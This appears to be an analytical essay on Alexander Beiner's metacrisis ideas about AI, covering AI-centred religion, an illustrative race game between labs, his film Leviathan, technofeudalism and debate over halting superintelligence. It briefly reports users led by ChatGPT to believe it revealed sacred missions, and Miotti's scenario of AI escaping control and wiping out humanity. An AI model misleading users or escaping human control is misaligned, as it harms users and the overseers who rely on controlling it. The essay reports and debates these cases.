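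Behaviour would be better evidence, but it is mixed. A Catholic chapel in Switzerland set up an AI Jesus for visitors in 2024, and a temple in Malaysia later introduced an AI version of the sea goddess Mazu. In both cases, an old religion was using a new tool. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) predicts that AI will reach further into religious life and notes that 72 per cent of American teenagers have used an AI companion, though presumably most did not do so for religious reasons. The cases closest to Beiner's title are private. Rolling Stone reported in 2025 on people who had come to believe, after long conversations with ChatGPT, that it was revealing cosmic truths or had given them a sacred mission. So AI has produced believers, but there is much less sign of lasting congregations with shared rituals and rules.

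### Why safe machines would not be enough

Suppose that nobody ever worships AI, and that engineers learn to make it do exactly what its owners ask. A metacrisis thinker would still expect trouble. The clearest explanation is in *The root cause*, a post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put many people into AI safety. The post takes the form of a dialogue between Amina, who runs an alignment project, and her despondent employee Diego. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.)

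Amina hopes that Anthropic will adopt their new technique. Diego asks about every other company, and about the models anyone can download. Amina says laws can deal with those, and Diego replies that politics is too slow. Even if all the models were aligned, he adds, other dangerous technologies would follow AI. He defines the metacrisis as the gap between the growing power of technology and a culture too immature to look after it. People in this culture assume that they are rivals by nature, that better technology is always good and that markets will solve their problems.

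Much of this argument is about incentives, as a small game shows. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down for safety or to race. The numbers are illustrative and are not Beiner's.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. A new safety technique doesn't change this if it takes time to use, because using it means slowing down. A technique that makes racing less dangerous may even make it more attractive.

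Suppose the people running the companies change, as Beiner hopes, and each company counts the other's result as well as its own. Slowing down becomes the better choice once each gives the other's result more than half the weight of its own. That is a lot to ask of a competitor, and both have to do it, because a company that changes alone slows down and gets 1 while its rival gets 4. A regulator could reach the same outcome with any penalty for racing worth more than 1 point. With a penalty of 2, racing brings 2 instead of 4 against a company that slows down and 0 against one that races, so slowing down is better in both cases.

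Beiner might not object to such a rule. In Psychedelics Today's *Psychedelics, Culture, and the Games We Play* (2025), he says that Moloch, his name for this kind of destructive competition, is about how "the rules of society are structured". Culture may still matter earlier, because a legislature is unlikely to pass the penalty unless enough voters want it. Cultural work would then be a way to get better rules, and people in AI governance could accept it without accepting any of the claims about the sacred.

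Metacrisis thinkers usually want more than this, because they also worry about what people would use obedient AI for. In organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a conversation with Schmachtenberger, the educator Nate Hagens argues that the whole economy has to grow. Banks create money when they lend it, but they don't create the interest, so borrowers as a group can repay only if the economy expands. If he is right, companies will use even obedient AI to extract and sell more, harming nature. His argument about interest is doubtful, because lenders spend much of the interest they receive and borrowers can earn it back. But shareholders and governments have many other reasons to want growth, so the worry about AI would still hold without it.

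### "We don't have time to fix society"

Amina's main objection is that cultures change slowly, while AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, may be only a few years away. She says that when a patient arrives with a heart attack, doctors use a defibrillator rather than prescribe a low-fat diet.

Diego has three answers. AGI may take much longer than she thinks, so some people should prepare for that case. Culture can change quickly, and he offers "skibidi toilet", an internet craze Amina has never heard of, as proof. Technology also speeds up cultural change, so people could use AI to bring about the culture they need.

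The first answer is sound but limited. The second does not distinguish fashions from values, since a generation can pick up a new joke in a month and keep its parents' views on money. The third is the riskiest because it would rely on products to change the culture when they are made by the companies whose culture is supposed to be the problem. Diego asks for less than his diagnosis suggests. He scores the metacrisis at 10 out of 10 for scale but only 2 for how much anyone can do about it, and wants a few people to work on it as a hedge while the others continue with alignment and governance.

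Readers commenting on *The root cause* criticised the vagueness more strongly. One listed several things that "solving the metacrisis" could mean, including reforming whole systems at once, changing how people relate to themselves, and spreading new ideas through books and workshops. Beiner's breathwork, courses and films fall mostly under the last two. The same reader doubted that one solution could fix five problems when five specialised solutions might each fix one.

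Another commenter, Thom, accepted that technology has made humanity more able to destroy itself but saw no proof that the culture is too immature to cope. Countries have cooperated to limit nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. If they managed that with the culture they had, it might make sense to strengthen the institutions they used. These cases are encouraging, but a CFC ban was easier to agree on than an AI treaty would be, because manufacturers could sell substitutes and countries didn't expect CFCs to give them a military advantage.

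In the dialogue, the writer replied to Thom that some things escape measurement. The writer conceded that the data on whether modern life has caused a mental health crisis are poor, but said that "it just feels so true". Personal experience is a reasonable place to start an inquiry, and Beiner's method depends on taking it seriously. But on Adventures Through The Mind, he and his host had warned that a feeling of resonance can make a false idea convincing.

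## Kainos and the case against inevitable superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, Beiner relaunched his Substack newsletter, *The Bigger Picture*, as *Kainos*, Greek for "new". He had started the newsletter in November 2022, and it had close to 30,000 subscribers a year later, according to episode notes collected by My Podcast Data. In the newsletter, he describes Kainos as a media platform and studio that blends sensemaking with "hope, imagination and impact". He publishes films, essays and interviews there, and the highest-paying members join live sessions with his guests. By the end of 2025, he was using Kainos to argue that nobody has to accept the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

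### *Leviathan*

Kainos released its first feature documentary, *Leviathan*, free online on 26 June 2025. In the 81-minute film, Beiner and Allpress ask why social trust is breaking down and how people might regain it. The title refers to a sea monster in the Hebrew Bible. Thomas Hobbes borrowed the name in 1651 for a state strong enough to stop frightened people from attacking one another.

Beiner looks beneath politics, to human psychology, for the answer. In November 2025 he told Psychedelics Today that the film explores the psychological source of Moloch, his name for destructive competition. People can feel deeply connected to the sacred, he said, but they also have an "incredibly blind, abstractive, greedy, self-destructive aspect". *Abstraction* means dealing with a simplified stand-in for something instead of the thing itself. For example, a bank uses a credit score to decide whether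 to lend, where a village shopkeeper would rely on years of acquaintance with a neighbour. The score lets strangers do business, but borrowers learn to protect their score, and the bank may turn away a reliable person whose score is low.

In notes from May 2025 in *The Kainos Podcast*, Beiner wrote that thirty years on the internet had led many people to confuse theory with reality. The big technology companies sell attention, so they always want more of it. On this view, they profit from the same habit of mind that estranges people from one another.

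Beiner had already written about abstraction on 1 May in *Ocean of Elephants*, an essay subtitled "How the tension between abstraction and embodiment is changing culture". It was one of his most polarising pieces in years, and he said he had taken a more fixed philosophical position in it than usual. After hearing from readers, he wrote that abstraction "frees us and traps us at the same time", because people also need it to imagine a different world.

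That concession makes it harder to blame abstraction. The Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink posted the film to nettime, a mailing list for critics of the internet, in August 2025. In *Leviathan, a film by Alexander Beiner*, Lovink (2025) called it an "odd mix" of the list's own kind of technology critique and a "new age" reading of recent events. He wondered whether it pointed to a possible coalition against the politics of Trump, Wilders and Orbán. David Garcia (2025), who had written with Lovink on media activism, replied the next day. He found the film ambitious and entertaining, and was glad it treated the loss of trust as a calamity. But he thought it leaned too heavily on the archive montages of the film-maker Adam Curtis, and said that blaming abstract thought "did not carry much explanatory power" for him.

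Survey data from the United States support Garcia's complaint. According to the General Social Survey, the share of people there who say most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018. Danes also use credit scores and smartphones, but the political scientists Kim Sønderskov and Peter Dinesen found that the share in Denmark rose from 47 per cent in 1979 to 79 per cent in 2009. Sønderskov and Dinesen attribute the rise partly to better education and better state institutions, so the difference between the two countries may depend more on how well their institutions work than on how abstractly their people think.

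### Who owns the machine

Two of the film's seven guests are known for arguments about ownership. Yanis Varoufakis, an economist who was Greece's finance minister in 2015, calls the present system *technofeudalism*. If a potter sells a bowl for £50 through an online marketplace that keeps £15, the marketplace's owner takes that £15 for controlling access to buyers, much as a feudal lord took part of the harvest for controlling the land. Users also work for the owner unpaid, since each review or search makes the platform more useful.

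The Monthly's 2023 review of Varoufakis's book on the subject quotes his comparison of the 2008 financial crash with the fall of the Soviet Union. He wrote that the left had lost its faith in 1991 and that believers in free markets had a similar shock in 2008. Varoufakis thinks capitalism has always survived by changing its form, but that this time it has changed into something that is no longer capitalism.

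In *Survival of the Richest* (2022), the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff explores what the owners expect to happen next. He describes five wealthy men who paid for his views on the future of technology and then asked how to live through the collapse of society. One had nearly finished a bunker and wanted to know how to keep control of his armed guards after the collapse. Rushkoff suggested treating the guards well now. The story closely fits the film's subject because the man's money could not get him people he could trust.

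Technofeudalism describes online marketplaces better than it describes the race to build AI. The critic Evgeny Morozov has objected that technology companies invest and compete on a huge scale, as capitalists do. A lord with secure rents has little need to spend tens of billions on data centres before a rival does. Lords did fight one another for land, so the comparison partly holds, but Moloch explains the AI race more simply. The choice of explanation affects the remedy, because breaking up one dominant owner might leave several smaller ones racing harder.

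### Domination and partnership

On 17 December 2025, Beiner published an interview with Riane Eisler, whose work he had first read in his early twenties. In 1938, when Eisler was seven, Gestapo men threw her father down the stairs, and her mother stood up to them and saved him. The family escaped to Cuba. Eisler later asked whether human societies had to be governed by the cruelty she had seen that night or could be governed by courage like her mother's.

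In *The Chalice and the Blade* (1987), Eisler answered with two models of society. A *domination* society ranks people and maintains the ranking by force. In a *partnership* society, men and women work together, communities share child-rearing, and the gap between rich and poor is small. She argues that many prehistoric groups lived in partnership, some for a thousand years, before warlike cultures displaced them.

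In his notes to the interview, Beiner takes this further. He argues that if people have lived without domination, then human nature does not require it. He also describes culture as the part of reality that people can change most within a lifetime, although geography and society shape them in ways they can't control. He sees extractive capitalism and narcissistic leaders as products of a culture, so he considers neither inevitable, and he concludes, "It's why AI superintelligence isn't inevitable."

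Archaeologists dispute Eisler's account of prehistory. At Talheim in Germany, around 5000 BC, attackers killed 34 men, women and children with stone tools and threw them into a pit, centuries before the invasions that Eisler blames for ending the peaceful age. One massacre does not refute her, because her case requires only that some societies lived in partnership. But those societies had no computers, and Beiner says the new society would be of a kind "that has never existed before". So the past can show that people are flexible, but not that a modern economy could work this way.

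The move from domination to superintelligence also requires Beiner to show that building a superintelligence is inherently an act of domination. Without that premise, his argument does not rule out a cooperative society building one to cure diseases, much as scientists from many countries worked together to build the particle accelerators at CERN. His remarks about living in relationship with the world suggest that he might try to defend the premise, but he does not do so in these notes.

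It is also easy to read too much into his sentence about superintelligence. People might be able to stop superintelligence but be wrong to do so, and they might have good reason to stop it even if the system building it is still strong.

### Could people stop it?

Eight days before Beiner's notes appeared, Noema published *The Politics Of Superintelligence* by James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork. O'Sullivan argues that companies manufacture the sense that superintelligence is inevitable. In his account, executives talk about artificial general intelligence as if it were a natural event. Investors then put in money because it seems close, researchers join the companies because the money is there, and governments hold back to avoid handicapping their own firms. This leaves other kinds of AI research short of resources, and the prediction may come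 true because people acted on it.

He also thinks the usual forecast that human-level AI is five to twenty years away is convenient for those who make it, because it is close enough to justify enormous investment now but far enough off to postpone any reckoning. He writes that when executives say nobody can stop progress, "what they mean is, you can't stop us."

Both men reject the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, but they would look for different ways to avoid it. O'Sullivan points to decisions by particular people, such as Microsoft's offer to hire Sam Altman and any staff who followed him after OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023. Courts and legislatures can intervene in decisions of that kind. Beiner looks for a deeper cause and finds it in a wound of not belonging, which he thinks drives people to try to control what they can't. His account might explain why the same pattern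 keeps returning, but it gives legislators less to act on.

O'Sullivan goes too far when he treats talk of catastrophe as a tool of the companies. Andrea Miotti, for example, wants an international treaty to ban superintelligence, and a ban would not help companies sell it. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it.

If superintelligence depends on investment, chips and electricity, people could in principle withhold them, but it is hard to get everyone to do so together. In the interview with Psychedelics Today, Beiner borrowed the idea of *value capture* from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Somebody joins Twitter hoping for good conversation, finds that the site rewards short, provocative posts, and eventually wants the rewards more than the conversation. Beiner said that a person stuck in such a game can leave or "play the game and betray yourself", and admitted that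 leaving is very hard for anyone whose income depends on staying.

An AI researcher is in a similar position. One who resigns keeps a clear conscience, but the company hires somebody else. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that about 1,337 employees signed a statement asking the United States to help them pace AI progress. They wanted someone to change the rules for everyone, which resigning would not do.

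Beiner hopes that enough people will refuse to play, but competition law could make even a joint refusal risky for rival AI companies. If the heads of several companies agreed to slow down, their customers might argue that they had formed a cartel to hold back a better product.

A government could impose the slowdown itself, but it would need to know which companies were complying. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes a June 2026 proposal for monitoring and enforcing an optional pause, and dismisses it as "a plaintive wail from the committee-room". The monitoring is more useful than that suggests. In the earlier example, two companies got 3 points each if both slowed down and 2 each if both raced. If they play every month, a company that secretly races gets 4 points a month until its rival notices and starts racing too, after which both get 2.

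If the rival notices after one month, the cheating company has gained 1 point and loses 1 in every later month, so by the third month it has lost more than it gained. If the rival takes a year to notice, the cheating company gains 12 points before losing any. Fast, reliable inspection can therefore sustain a pause even when each company cares only about itself. Inspection fails if a few months' lead would let the winner dominate permanently, because the winner would never face the later losses. Many people in the race fear that superintelligence would give the winner this kind of dominance.

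Inspection also requires inspectors, forms and audits, which Beiner is suspicious of. In May 2025 he called getting rid of excessive bureaucracy "essential for healthy systems change", and praised Pennsylvania's governor for reopening a collapsed motorway bridge in 12 days by declaring an emergency. He suggested that bureaucracy may be an addiction to abstraction and "a form of spiritual domination". He was objecting to excess, and a rule about data centres need not be excessive, but an AI pause would rely on the kind of remote, technical administration that he thinks cuts people off from life.

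Beiner's modest claim that superintelligence is not inevitable still holds after the events of 2026. Nobody has shown that it must come, and people inside the companies are asking for help to slow down. But their appeal also suggests that changing developers' minds would not be enough without rules that also bind their rivals.

### Should they?

Miotti argues for a ban because he thinks superintelligence is dangerous. According to Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which argues against him, he expects systems like ChatGPT and Claude to abruptly become superintelligent, after which they might escape control, give themselves new goals and wipe out humanity. The article accepts that advanced AI needs thoughtful regulation but calls this scenario a familiar science fiction trope. That reply is weak because atomic bombs also appeared in fiction before physicists built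 them.

Beiner's reason for wanting another path would still hold if the danger turned out to be small. He asks whether people will "try to dominate reality, or work in relationship with it", and in his notes to the Eisler interview he does not estimate the probability of catastrophe, predict a date for superintelligence or propose a treaty. Someone who shares his values could oppose even a perfectly safe superintelligence because a few companies would own it, or because people would come to rely on it instead of one another.

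The weakness of this position is that it leaves out what people would give up. A patient with an incurable disease may care more about losing a treatment than about the spirit in which a company developed it. Beiner could answer that medical research does not need superintelligence, and for many diseases he may be right. But he would have to make that case disease by disease, and it will get harder to make as AI discovers more.

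### Is the system reaching its limits?

In the same notes, written in December 2025, Beiner writes that domination is coming up against "the limit of what it can extract, control and mimic". He says that as more people see its emptiness, a space opens for something new. Events in 2026 offer a first test of this claim.

If the limit on mimicry means that AI was about to stop improving, the evidence from 2026 counts against that prediction. The employees who asked for help in pacing AI progress would have had little reason to ask if progress were stalling. Clark also discusses a forecast by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing power might become at least ten times more expensive in the coming years because AI systems will use so much of it. Patel may be wrong about the price, but he is describing an industry whose demand for computing power is still growing.

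The computer scientist Cal Newport expects a technical limit, arguing in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. If he is right, Beiner's conclusion is true for a reason unrelated to culture, and even a society wholly devoted to domination would fail to build superintelligence. Newport may be right, since rapid progress does not guarantee mastery of nearly every field. But the pace of progress in 2026 gives little reason to expect AI developers to reach a technical limit soon.

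Beiner probably had something less technical in mind. A system can grow more capable while people lose faith in it, as the Soviet Union went on building missiles after many of its citizens had stopped believing in communism. If so, better AI does not refute him. But he does not say how to tell when the limit is near. The Soviet example is also a problem for his argument, because disbelief lasted for years there before anything changed, and a few years may decide an AI race.

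### Using the tools

Beiner is friendlier to AI in practice than his argument might suggest. In 2024 he helped promote a film his friend Ari Kuschnir made with AI, in which Donald Trump drinks ayahuasca. It had a million views within a week. Kuschnir followed it with scenes of world leaders having spiritual awakenings, and Beiner praised these as beautiful, implausible futures that do not hide behind irony. Beiner and Allpress credit Kuschnir with "AI creative consultancy" on *Leviathan*. Beiner also told Psychedelics Today that he had used ChatGPT for research and had learned from it that the film's central thesis closely resembled an idea of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan.

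Using a tool while opposing its owner is not in itself a contradiction. Trade unionists organise by telephone without endorsing the telephone company, and someone who wants to reach viewers of AI videos may have to make them. Kuschnir's films also serve Beiner's purpose. If people accept superintelligence partly because they can't picture anything else, a film that vividly shows another future is a reasonable response.

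Beiner's own standards are stricter than this defence, though. He has long held that how people do something matters as much as what they do, and that a medium shapes its message. By those standards, it matters that commercial video generators learn from other people's work and that the fees go to the companies he calls technofeudal. The subject of *Leviathan* makes the problem more serious. A viewer who knows Kuschnir's work will see that Trump did not drink ayahuasca, but someone who comes across a less absurd clip without its context may think it is real, and each convincing fake gives people another reason to doubt real footage. Beiner planned to discuss the tensions around AI art with Kuschnir, so he knows they exist, but a film-maker worried about lost trust has more reason than most to label such images clearly.

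Beiner's remarks on technology in general are mixed. When Joe Moore, the host of Psychedelics Today, said that every technology has a bright side and a shadow side and that "that ship has sailed", Beiner agreed completely and answered, "We gotta ride the wave." They were talking mainly about the arrival of psychedelics in medicine and business. But that attitude makes a technology feel inevitable, and the interview came out three weeks before he denied that superintelligence was inevitable. He uses existing AI products but objects to their makers' goals.

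In May 2025, Beiner announced that he would hold his Instagram account at exactly 69,000 followers because he was sick of "feeding the technofeudal machine". He took the idea from steady-state economics, which holds that an economy on a finite planet cannot grow for ever, and wondered whether a culture has a similar limit on attention. Within a week the account had reached 69,100, and he was removing inactive followers.

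The cap does little to reduce Instagram's revenue. The company earns money from the time people spend looking at advertisements, and the cap does not limit how much time 69,000 followers spend there. Beiner announced the cap in an Instagram video. In October he told readers that Kainos would put some video essays and interviews only on YouTube and Instagram, and asked them to subscribe there, though he may have meant a separate Kainos account. The cap makes more sense as a defence against value capture, because a writer who has decided in advance that more followers are worth nothing has less reason to write what would attract them.
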